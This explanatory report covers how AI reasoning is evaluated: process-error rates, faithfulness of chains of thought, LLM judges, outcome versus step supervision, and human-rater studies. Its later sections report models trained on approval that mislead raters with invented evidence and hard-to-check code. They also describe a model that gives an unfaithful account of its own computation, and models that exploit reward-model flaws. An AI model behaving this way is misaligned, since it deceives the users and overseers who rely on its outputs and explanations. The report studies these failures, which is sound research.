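# Evaluating the logic of AI reasoning beyond human approval and benchmark scores

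## Answers, reasoning steps and what a score measures

A large language model is an AI system trained on text to produce more text. It usually answers a hard question by writing out a series of steps and then stating a result. People mostly evaluate the response by comparing the result with a known answer or by asking a reader whether the response is good. Neither method requires checking the steps, and a result can be right even when the steps are wrong.

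In an old example from school arithmetic, a pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the 6 on top and the 6 underneath, and writes 1/4. The answer is correct, since 16 goes into 64 four times, but the step is invalid. The 6 in 16 means six ones, the 6 in 64 means six tens, and crossing out a digit is not division. The same move turns 12/24 into 1/4, when the right answer is 1/2. Apart from trivial cases such as a shared final zero, it gives the right answer for only four fractions below one with a two-digit numerator and denominator: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98.

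A teacher marking from an answer key gives full marks for 1/4, just as for a pupil who divided the numerator and denominator by 16. A teacher who reads the working records that the final answer is right but the step that produced it is invalid.

The same terms apply to language models. The *final answer* is the result a model states at the end, which a grader can compare with a reference answer. The *reasoning text*, also called the chain of thought, is the written steps that come before or with the final answer. The division into steps is partly a convention. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treats each line of a solution as a step. A *valid step* follows from the problem's premises and the steps before it. A *process error* is an invalid, unsupported or miscalculated step, whether or not the final answer is correct.

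Studies differ in what they ask graders to count as an error. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that a solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label each step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral covering steps that were technically valid but poor suggestions. Error rates from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the graders had similar instructions.

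The *process-error rate*, which Uesato and colleagues call the trace error rate, is the share of correct-answer solutions that contain at least one process error. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 problems correctly, and 9 of those 90 solutions contain a process error. Its accuracy is 90%, its process-error rate is 10%, and it has solved 81 problems by valid steps. The rate excludes wrong answers because anyone with an answer key can already filter them out, but can't use the key to detect a bad argument for a right answer.

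### Four properties of reasoning

"Good reasoning" can refer to several properties, and a text can have some without the others. In logic, an argument is *valid* if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Validity and Soundness*). A model is *consistent* if its answers to different questions can all be true together. A model's reasoning text is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that led the model to its answer.

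Each row below shows one property failing while the others hold, as far as logic allows.

| What fails | First line | Second line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validity | Every square has four sides, and a chessboard has four sides. | So a chessboard is a square. |
| Soundness | All metals float on water, and sodium is a metal. | So sodium floats on water. |
| Consistency | 91 = 7 × 13, so 91 is not prime. | The primes between 90 and 100 are 91 and 97. (A separate question, answered without steps.) |
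| Faithfulness | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1. | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so 36 + 59 = 95. (The model reached 95 partly by another route.) |

The chessboard argument has true premises and a true conclusion, but it is invalid, because the same reasoning would make every four-sided door a square. A sound argument must be valid and have true premises, so this one meets only the second condition. The sodium argument is valid, and sodium does float, but one of its premises is false because most metals sink. An argument with either flaw can still reach the right answer, so checking answers against a key doesn't detect either flaw.

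Consistency is harder to isolate, because two conclusions that follow validly from true premises are both true and so cannot contradict each other. All the reasoning shown in the table's example is sound only because the second answer, which is wrong, comes without any steps. Consistency is still worth testing, since a contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, even when nobody knows which one or what the right answer is. Agreement proves much less, since someone who believes that all metals float can answer many questions from that belief without contradicting themselves. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) found that models often contradict themselves by writing proofs that contain inferences they reject in isolation.

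Every line of the addition in the last row is sound. The example is a real one, which *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes from earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the company Anthropic. Researchers traced the model's internal computation and found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When they asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described carrying the one. *Right Answer, Wrong Reasoning* (2026), from the German machine-learning research centre MCML, compares this sort of behaviour to that of a student who already knows the answer and works backwards to justify it.

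For Barez and colleagues, faithful reasoning text must identify the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate, but it need not record everything inside the model. An experimenter can test a step by replacing it with its negation. If the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant to the answer. An experimenter can also plant a hint. In one of their examples, the question is the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, and the prompt falsely states that the three sides add up to 32. If a model changes its answer from 30 to 32 without mentioning the hint, its text has left out the real cause.

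Reasoning can also be both unfaithful and invalid. In another of their examples, a model wrongly calculates the hypotenuse of the same triangle as 16, then uses 13 a few lines later without comment and gets the correct perimeter. A reader who followed the written steps literally would get 33. The solution contains a process error and its text does not explain its answer, but it gets full marks when graded against an answer key.

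Some papers use "sound" and "faithful" differently from this report. Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought "sound" when it follows the proper standards of reasoning for its field, which is closer to validity as defined here. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some researchers call output "faithful" when it is true to the user's input, rather than to the model's own process. Both senses of "faithful" differ from plausibility, the appearance of coherence that makes a text convincing. Faithfulness to the model's process is also hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that nobody can observe this process directly, so researchers rely on proxies whose results can differ between tasks and models.

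Researchers disagree about how much the reasoning text reveals. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls the intermediate text "mumblings", words that may help a model find an answer without describing how it did so. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that the model "is reasoning like a human would". Someone checking a proof can set this dispute aside, because they need only valid steps and true premises, wherever the proof came from. But someone who reads the text to predict how the model will handle the next problem also needs it to be faithful to how the model reached its answer.

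### How people collect approval and compute accuracy

*Human approval* is a rater's judgment that an output is correct, good or better than another. Organisations mainly collect it as ratings or pairwise preferences. In a rating, a person scores one response on a scale or with a thumbs up or down. In a pairwise preference, a person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The public site LMArena uses pairwise preferences to compare models.

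Analysts commonly use the Bradley–Terry model to turn such votes into a ranking. It assigns each system a strength *s* and takes the probability that a rater prefers A to B to be 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). The strengths summarize the votes alone, so a vote from a rater who checked every line counts the same as one from a rater who went by tone and layout. If two responses simplify 16/64 to 1/4, one with a valid method and the other by cancelling the sixes, the invalid one can win because it reads better.

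A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) describes the standard benchmark as a dataset, an answer key and a grading step. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's final answer matches the key. The answers are usually yes or no, a multiple-choice letter, a number or a short formula, because a program can compare these easily. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, every answer is an integer, so the program only has to compare two strings.

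Answers to harder questions take more care to grade, because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as 1/4 and 0.25. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, a platform for evaluating mathematics. MathArena used algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions until August 2026, when it switched to a language model that compares each final answer with the reference. When the team tested the new grader on its older research questions, the grader agreed with the true label on 99.65% of responses. That is excellent accuracy on final answers, but it does not measure whether the working is sound, because the working does not enter the score.

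### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

Developers face the same choice when they train models. *Outcome supervision* means training or scoring a model by its final answer alone. This is easy when a program can check the answers, but it would reward the pupil who cancels sixes. *Process supervision* means training or scoring a model by whether its individual steps are correct. That pupil would lose marks, and the grading would show where the mistake was, but someone has to judge the steps, and human labels are expensive.

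Developers train a *process reward model* (PRM) on those labels to score each step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores to get the probability that the whole solution is correct, so ten steps each rated 95% likely to be right give a solution score of about 60%. PRMs learn from imperfect labels and make mistakes of their own. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model in training can learn to exploit those mistakes, raising its score without reasoning any better.

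An *LLM judge* is a general language model that a developer prompts to grade another model's output. It may compare a final answer with a key, choose between two responses or look for errors in the steps. These tasks differ a lot in difficulty, and MathArena's near-perfect record on the easiest does not carry over to the others. Dekoninck and colleagues cite research showing that judges of proofs can favour their own output, and report that in their experience such judges tend to give scores that are too high.

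### Scores near the ceiling

The gap between answers and steps matters more now that strong models get most of the answers right. Language models took roughly three years to pass 90% on GSM8K, according to *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. Newer tests have stayed difficult for less time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 97% on the 2026 editions of two American school competitions, the AIME and the HMMT, and MathArena retired both from its active suite. MathArena now draws questions from new research papers, but GPT-6.1 Sol still scored between 90% and 97% on the August to October 2026 editions of its final-answer test. The same model did less well on MathArena's tests of other skills, scoring between 80% and 86% on one that asks for proofs of false statements and 36% on one that requires computer-checkable proofs. Scores on some engineering tests are also close to the maximum.

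The pattern extends beyond mathematics. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning they no longer separated models well. Developers have reacted by changing which scores they publish. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 had no reported scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, or MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

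Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that a benchmark can still rank other models when only the best two or three score around 95%, and that it becomes obsolete only when most models pass 90%. This argument does not address process errors, because a score of 97% does not measure the reasoning behind the correct answers. The process-error rate among those answers could in principle be anything from zero to 100%.

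A high average can also hide unreliable answers. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote simple questions in families of four. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. When a model had to get all four questions in a family right to earn credit, their average fell to 85.8%.

This doesn't mean that the steps behind high scores are usually bad. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where graders mark written proofs, GPT-5.5 scored 98% after MathArena's team reviewed the grades. But grading proofs takes time and expertise, and Dekoninck and colleagues call checking model-written proofs one of the main bottlenecks in using these systems for research. An open problem has no answer key, so a mathematician can judge a proposed proof only by its steps.

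## What theory says a score can establish

Let *a* be a model's accuracy on a benchmark and *e* its process-error rate, the share of its correct answers that involve at least one invalid step. The model then solves a share *a*(1 − *e*) of the questions by valid steps alone. The score gives *a* but is consistent with any *e* from 0 to 1.

If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and *e* is 2%, 18 of the correct solutions contain a process error and 882 are valid throughout. If *e* is 50%, only 450 are valid. The score is 90% in both cases. A weaker model with 80% accuracy and an *e* of 2% would rank lower on the benchmark, yet it would have 784 valid solutions, 334 more than the model with an *e* of 50%. Even a test with a million questions would give a very precise estimate of *a* but no estimate of *e*.

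Whether an *e* of 50% is plausible depends on *g*, the chance that a flawed solution still ends in the right answer. If valid solutions always end in the right answer, then *e* = *g*(1 − *a*) / (*a*(1 − *g*)). When accuracy *a* is 90%, a *g* of 25%, the success rate of blind guessing among four options, gives an *e* of 3.7%, and a *g* of 80% gives 44%. A benchmark doesn't measure *g*, which probably varies a lot between questions. Flawed working is more likely to reach the right answer to a yes-or-no question than to one whose answer is a seven-digit integer.

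### How step errors add up

A longer argument has more steps that can fail. If each of *N* steps fails with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance that every step is valid is (1 − ε)^*N*. If each step is 99% reliable, a 50-step argument is wholly valid about 60.5% of the time, and a 100-step argument about 37%. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, points out that the 100-step argument still averages 99 correct steps. A grader who averages marks over steps would therefore give almost full marks to a set of arguments that are mostly invalid.

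*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) uses the same formula to predict how often a model gets the right final answer. To do this, the paper explicitly makes a further assumption that the answer is right if and only if every step is right. Under that assumption, no right answer has a flawed step behind it, so *e* is zero by definition. The formula is safer as an estimate of how often an argument is wholly valid than as an estimate of accuracy.

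A model that corrects itself violates both assumptions. Suppose each step taken from a sound position has a 1% chance of introducing an error, and each step after an error has a 50% chance of returning the model to a sound position. Over 50 steps, 60.5% of its solutions contain no error, but about 98% end in the right answer. The process-error rate is then about 38%. Whether that figure is alarming depends partly on the grading rule. Few readers would object to a mistake that the model points out and fixes, although Uesato and colleagues' instructions count a step that a solver would have to undo as an error. An unannounced recovery, like the triangle solution that calculates a side as 16 and then uses 13, is a flaw under any sensible rule.

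Errors also cluster. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that models lost track of a problem's state 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 8.9% of the time after a wrong one. Clustering concentrates errors in fewer solutions, so for a given average error rate, more solutions contain no errors. Those two rates imply an average of about 3.3% per step. Independent errors at that average would leave 18.8% of 50-step solutions error-free, while the clustered errors leave 20.7%, so the correction is small here.

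Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025) raise a stronger objection in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They argue that only about 5% to 10% of the tokens (word fragments) in a model's output depend on distant context, and that a few decision points determine reliability. If the number of these points stops growing as the text gets longer, the risk of failure stops growing too. This is a good reason not to apply the formula token by token. The objection is weaker when the formula is applied to substantive steps, since a proof with 50 of them has 50 places to fail.

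Checking each step several times slows the decay, again if errors are independent. Guo (2026), in a doctoral thesis also called *The Deterministic Horizon*, gives an example in which each step has a 5% error rate and the whole chain may fail at most 10% of the time. Without checking, the longest chain that meets this target is two steps. If the model generates three candidates for each step and keeps the majority choice, the limit rises to about 13 steps. But candidates from one model tend to share mistakes. In Guo's example of a 12-step regulatory assistant, the formula for independent candidates gives an upper bound of 3.2% on the failure rate, but the measured rate is about 4.7%.

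### What an audit can show

The direct way to estimate *e* is to have experts read a random sample of the solutions with right answers. Ten careful readings can distinguish extreme values of *e* better than a million graded answers can. A sample of ten will include at least one flawed solution 99.9% of the time if *e* is 50%, but only 18% of the time if *e* is 2%.

Showing that *e* is very low takes more work. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that the experts find no flaws in 300 solutions is (1 − *p*)^300. This equals 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. Any higher rate would produce at least one flaw more than 95% of the time, so finding none gives a 95% upper bound of about 1%. With no flaws found, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 solutions with no flaws. If the experts had found 6 flaws in the 300, the estimate would be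 2%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.7% to 4.3%.

The bound holds only for the kind of solution the experts sampled. Finding no flaws in 300 answers to school problems is weak evidence about research proofs or the next version of the model. The bound also assumes that the experts catch every flaw. If they catch only 55% of flawed solutions, finding none in 300 gives an upper bound of 1.8%.

### Correcting for an imperfect checker

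Experts are expensive, so developers often use an LLM judge or a process reward model to look for flaws. Its raw count is misleading in two ways, because it misses some flawed solutions and flags some sound ones. Let *sensitivity* be the share of flawed solutions that the checker flags, and *specificity* the share of sound solutions that it passes. (Studies that treat a correct solution as the positive case swap the two names, and call the share of flawed solutions rejected the true negative rate.) The flagged rate is then

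flagged rate = *e* × sensitivity + (1 − *e*) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for *e* gives

*e* = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose that a checker with sensitivity 0.55 and specificity 0.95 flags 15% of the solutions. The formula gives (0.15 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.55 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.50, or 20%. The counts for 1,000 solutions with right answers confirm it:

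| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process error | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| No process error | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The raw rate is too low here, but it can also be too high. If *e* were 2%, the same checker would flag 6% of solutions, and most of its flags would be false alarms. This checker's missed errors and false alarms balance when *e* is 10%.

Rogan and Gladen developed the correction in 1978 for medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges and add confidence intervals that allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Developers have to estimate those rates from solutions that people have labelled, and this is often the weak point. If the sensitivity and specificity above came from 100 flawed and 100 sound solutions, the basic version of the paper's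 variance formula gives a corrected estimate of 20% plus or minus 9 percentage points. Running the checker on unlimited further solutions would reduce the margin only to about 8 points. More human labels, particularly of sound solutions, would reduce it much further, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate.

The method breaks down when the flagged rate falls below the false-alarm rate, because the estimate turns negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points, set negative estimates to zero, but zero can be badly wrong. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a batch of customer transactions in which an LLM judge flagged nothing and human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, which no formula can recover from a count of zero.

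A weak checker is a problem even when it does flag something. The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is zero for a checker that flags at random, and the closer it gets to zero, the more the formula magnifies errors in its inputs. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, calculated this denominator for Mistral Large as a judge marking answers to biology questions right or wrong. It was 0.38 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another, so an estimate for the second model that used the judge's error rates on the first would be far off. On these questions, a comparison that used one set of error rates for both models ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence.

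The same thing could easily happen with process errors. Suppose a second model has an *e* of 30%, but its flaws are subtler and the checker above catches only 30% of them. The checker flags 12.5% of its solutions, and the formula with the old sensitivity gives an *e* of 15%. The second model then looks better than the first, which had an *e* of 20%, even though it is worse. Better models may well make subtler mistakes, so a developer needs new human labels for each model before trusting a comparison.

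### Whether answers can replace step labels

Developers want to know whether training on answers alone can produce good reasoning. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on the final result, is statistically no harder than process supervision, which gives feedback on each step, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. The result is about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that earn reward.

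In this setup, a solution is a sequence of *H* steps, and each step has a true reward that depends on the current state and the step taken. A dataset for process supervision lists the reward of every step, while one for outcome supervision lists only the total for each solution. The learner splits the outcome data in half. It fits a reward function to the first half so that the predicted step rewards add up to the recorded totals. It then uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards on the second half, and runs any method designed for step-by-step data.

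The obvious worry is that errors in the fitted rewards could cancel, with one step rated too high and another too low. The proof handles this by using the fact that many solutions pass through the same state. If the rewards before that state were badly wrong in varying ways, the rewards after it could not cancel all of them, and some totals would fail to match. Theorem 1 bounds the error in the predicted average reward of a new policy, meaning a new way of choosing steps, by a constant times

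*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* log(|*R*|/δ) / *n*),

where *n* is the number of recorded solutions, |*R*| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed chance of failure. *C* measures coverage: it is the largest factor by which the new policy favours any state and step compared with the policy that produced the data. To keep the error bound fixed, *n* has to grow as *H*³, so twice as many steps call for eight times as much data. That is a lot, but much better than exponential growth, where every added step multiplies the requirement.

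The theorem assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates, that the solutions are independent samples from one fixed policy, and that *C* is not too large. The last assumption is hard to meet for language models. If the state is the whole text so far, two different texts never lead to the same state, so *C* has to cover entire solutions. A new policy that is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 particular steps is about a million times as likely to write the whole sequence. In discussing DPO, a popular training method, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage measure loses its advantage when models work token by token.

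A more basic reason the theorem doesn't cover flawed steps behind right answers is that its outcome signal is the sum of the true step rewards, not a mark from an answer key. Suppose each valid step in a ten-step solution earns 0.1. A solution with one invalid step totals 0.9, but an answer key gives it full marks if the final answer is right. A signal of 0.9 would already reflect the flaw. If the whole reward instead goes to the final answer, the theorem does apply to ordinary training on an answer key, but the step rewards no longer measure validity, and the best policy is whichever gets the most right answers, by any route. In either case, the theorem gives no reason to expect training on answers to remove invalid steps that lead to right answers.

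A second result in the paper has the same limit. Developers often label steps automatically by having a model continue from each step many times and recording how often it reaches the right answer. Jia and colleagues prove that a step's *advantage*, the amount by which it raises the expected final reward, is a sound basis for such labels, whereas using the expected final reward itself can lead to a worse policy. But if the reward comes from an answer key, the invalid step of crossing out the sixes in 16/64 has a positive advantage, because it leads straight to 1/4.

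The theorem also covers only offline learning, which uses a fixed dataset. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to systems that gather new data as they learn. It presents an efficient method for many problems, but also includes a two-step problem where the equivalence fails, because learning from outcomes takes exponentially more samples than learning from step rewards as the number of reward parameters grows.

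### When step labels repay their cost

Emadi reaches a more pessimistic conclusion for long chains. In this model, each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step, leaving at most a fraction η of the statistical signal. The number of outcomes needed to detect a bad step grows as (1/η)^*k*, where *k* is the number of steps left before the end. In one example with η = 0.9, a million outcomes are enough to judge steps up to about 110 from the end. With η = 0.7, the limit falls to about 32. Emadi argues that the 2025 equivalence does not apply to long chains because the coverage factor grows exponentially with length.

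This result bears more directly on right answers with flawed steps, because the signal can fade when a model recovers from an error. If the model has a 50% chance of recovering at each step, as in the earlier example, an error ten steps before the end lowers the chance of a right answer by less than 0.1 percentage points. Errors that the model routinely recovers from are therefore the hardest to detect from outcomes. But elsewhere Emadi defines success in tasks of sequential validity as every step being correct, which excludes right answers with flawed steps.

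Guo offers a rule for deciding when to pay for step labels to train a verifier, a program that judges solutions. According to the rule, if different models can produce the same distribution of final answers through different intermediate steps, outcome supervision needs about *n*/ln *n* times as many training examples as process supervision for solutions of *n* steps, or 6.7 times as many at 20 steps. Guo recommends comparing two trained models to test whether this condition holds, and paying for step labels if it does.

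The stated bounds do not support that rule. For a training set of *T* examples, Guo's upper bound on the error with step labels is proportional to *n* ln(*T*/*n*)/*T*, and the lower bound with outcome labels is proportional to *n* ln(*T*)/*T*. The factor *n* cancels, leaving only a logarithmic difference. With 20 steps, a target error of 15% and a model complexity constant of 100, the two bounds guarantee a ratio of about 1.4, not 6.7. The longer proof in the appendix is worse for the rule, because its final sample sizes are smaller for outcome supervision than for process supervision. Guo reports measuring a ratio of 4.8 on competition problems averaging 14.3 steps, close to the predicted 5.4, but agreement at one average length cannot confirm how the ratio changes with length.

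Even a correct ratio would not settle which approach costs less, because it counts examples rather than labels. A 20-step example needs 20 step labels, so using 6.7 times fewer examples still means buying about three times as many labels. An answer key, by contrast, supplies outcome labels almost for free. The verifier's target is also whether a solution reaches the right answer, so accepting a right answer with flawed working would not count as an error.

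A model can learn about the steps of a solution from its outcome when the two are closely linked. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses models that write out their thoughts about a solution before predicting whether it succeeds. If the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome, and the model cannot guess the outcome without checking the solution, then its thoughts must contain information about the steps for its predictions to be accurate. If the link is loose, the model may predict accurately without that information. A developer could estimate how loose the link is by auditing a sample of right and wrong answers together and counting how many of the flawed solutions still reached the right answer. This is the quantity *g*, which cannot be determined from accuracy alone.

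## Experiments on what human raters notice

An audit can only count the flaws its readers catch, and the same limit applies to the quick ratings and votes that developers collect in far larger numbers. Researchers can measure how much raters catch by giving them outputs that have already been reliably judged. The results depend heavily on how much time the raters have and how the model was trained to write.

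### Training a model to win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train a model on approval. People judge a set of outputs, a *reward model* learns to predict their judgments, and the language model learns to write outputs that the reward model scores highly. The experiment tested whether RLHF makes a model more correct or only more convincing. People judged outputs from two small models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, each with about 7 billion parameters, before and after RLHF.

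Llama 2 answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. It chose between two answers and argued for its choice. DeepSeek-Coder wrote programs for problems from the APPS collection. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

The team hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs. The readers could see the passage and had 3 minutes per question, while the programmers had 10 minutes per program and could run it on their own test inputs. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and the team did not tell them whether an output came from before or after training.

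The team trained the question-answering model twice, once with a general reward model trained on votes from LMArena (then called Chatbot Arena) and once with a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions. For programs, the team rewarded passing a problem's two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had relied on about two simple tests per program. This reward's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between raters.

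Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups, but the raters' judgments changed a lot:

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in human approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

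An error rate of 58.5% on a yes-or-no judgment is worse than random guessing. With the general reward, the share of wrong answers that raters caught fell from 53% to 30%, so a correction based on the 53% figure would have badly underestimated the new model's errors. Raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the change.

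The outputs were harder to judge after training. Llama 2 made up evidence both before and after, but before training the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and some arguments switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent, their fallacies were subtler and the made-up evidence was more convincing. One rater accepted a wrong answer about open-access publishing because of its "statement and statistics", which the model had made up. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions. Raters who could not follow the code relied on running tests, and wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote.

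These results concern wrong answers that looked right. Wen and colleagues counted an output as correct if it chose the right answer, even if it supported that answer with an invented quotation, so the experiment doesn't estimate the process-error rate. A 5,000-token passage is somewhat under 4,000 words, and most adults would need well over ten minutes to read it. Because of the time limit, the question-answering results show what people accept when they can't read the whole source.

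### A flaw in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a more serious problem in the experiment's code. During training, the code cut each story off after 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left 86% to 88% of the questions without enough information to answer them. The reward models received none of the story. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not check whether its answers were correct, so they could reward almost nothing except a persuasive style.

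Chandna and colleagues reran the setup with the general reward, but supplied full stories, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training (guessing would get 50%). When they cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though accuracy no longer fell as reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended on the older model or the prompt as well as on the missing text.

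The critics did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two setups. In programming, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem statements, which is less severe. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, adds that the critics would be somewhat surprised if these issues explained most of the programming effect. It includes a reply from the original team, who argue that truncation is common in practice and that withholding the story mimics raters who have no time to check it.

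The reply reasonably describes hurried raters, but it doesn't justify hiding the story from the model that has to answer. The critique doesn't affect the measurements of the raters, who did accept 65% to 70% of the wrong answers they saw after the model's training. It does undermine the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such answers. The programming result is the stronger evidence for that claim, though it comes from ten students and one small model.

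Training on right answers alone can also make a model's working harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. They gave contractors 45 seconds per solution and told them to judge the solution rather than its final answer. As training on answers continued, the model got more problems right, but the contractors became slower and less accurate. The model had started to solve each problem several times, and later its text became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

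Kirchner and colleagues then tried a different reward, which also depended on whether a much smaller model rated the solution as convincing. They trained the small model to tell correct solutions from wrong ones that the larger model had written to fool it. Over several rounds, the contractors' accuracy on the honest solutions recovered to its level before training. The larger model still improved at mathematics, though less than it did when trained on answers alone. How much raters notice therefore depends partly on the text, and developers can train models to write text that is easier to check.

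### Errors that an overall score hides

In an earlier experiment, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured what people like separately from the errors they notice. The experiment used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, and another marked which of ten kinds of error it contained. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

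Refusing a reasonable request lowered a response's overall score the most. Factual errors lowered it much less, and so did "inconsistency", which in this paper means misrepresenting information in the user's request. A response could therefore get a good overall score despite a factual error that other people had noticed.

The second experiment tested whether tone affects which errors people notice. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Other instructions called for simple or technical language. Because changing the tone might also change the number of real mistakes, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves.

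The crowdworkers missed factual errors, and they missed more in assertive responses. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers reported more. Complexity had no significant effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), although this could partly be because better responses sound more confident.

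These crowdworkers were explicitly told to look for factual errors, so instructions alone don't make raters check carefully. Their general impression of a response seems to have affected their answers. When the team showed a response next to the wrong prompt, crowdworkers marked it as less factual, although its facts were the same. The study is limited because the models date from 2023, the researchers served as their own experts, and none of the tasks required a long chain of reasoning.

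### Votes on public leaderboards

Leaderboards supply far more votes, and on newer models, but a vote records only which response someone preferred, so an analyst needs a separate measure of correctness to find out how much it matters. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed 128,317 LMArena votes from 2024 and 2025. They used a language model, GLM 5.2, to score the factual accuracy of each response from 0 to 10, and estimated the separate effects of accuracy and style.

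Accuracy mattered most, but mainly at the bottom of the scale. Between two otherwise similar responses, a typical user would pick one scored 7 for accuracy over one scored 3 in 73% of cases, but a perfect 10 over a 7 in only 57%. A response one standard deviation longer, or roughly three times the length, would win 60% of the time. Together, these estimates imply that a longer response scored 7 would beat a perfect response of ordinary length slightly more than half the time. Users catch gross failures, but a good answer with one bad step probably scores near the top of the scale, where accuracy has little effect on their choices.

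The accuracy scores are uncertain. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, put about 81% of responses in the same broad band (low, middle or high) as the first. Random errors in the scores would make voters look less sensitive to accuracy than they are, so the true effect may be larger.

Style may also carry real information about quality, perhaps because better models write clearer answers. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government. Answers with bold text or more varied vocabulary tended to win more often, even after adjusting for length and other features. But adjusting the ranking for style did not bring it closer to tests of capability. Its correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure based on benchmarks, was 0.72 before any adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting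 (a difference well within the margin of error), and 0.64 after adjusting for all the measured features.

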